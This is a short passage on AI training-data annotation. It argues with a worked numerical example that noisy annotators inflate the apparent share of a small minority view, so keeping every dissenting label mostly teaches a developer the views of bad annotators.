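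Leaving bad labels in also harms minorities, especially small ones. Suppose that only five of the hundred annotators hold the minority view and 80 hold the majority view, with the same ten coin-flippers and five reversers as before. On a disputed comparison, the minority's answer gets five votes from the minority, five from the coin-flippers and five from the reversers. The minority then appears to be 15% of the population, although it makes up only 6% of the sincere annotators. Two thirds of the votes for its answer come from people who don't share its view, so a developer who kept every dissenting label to learn what the minority wants would be learning mostly from bad annotators.
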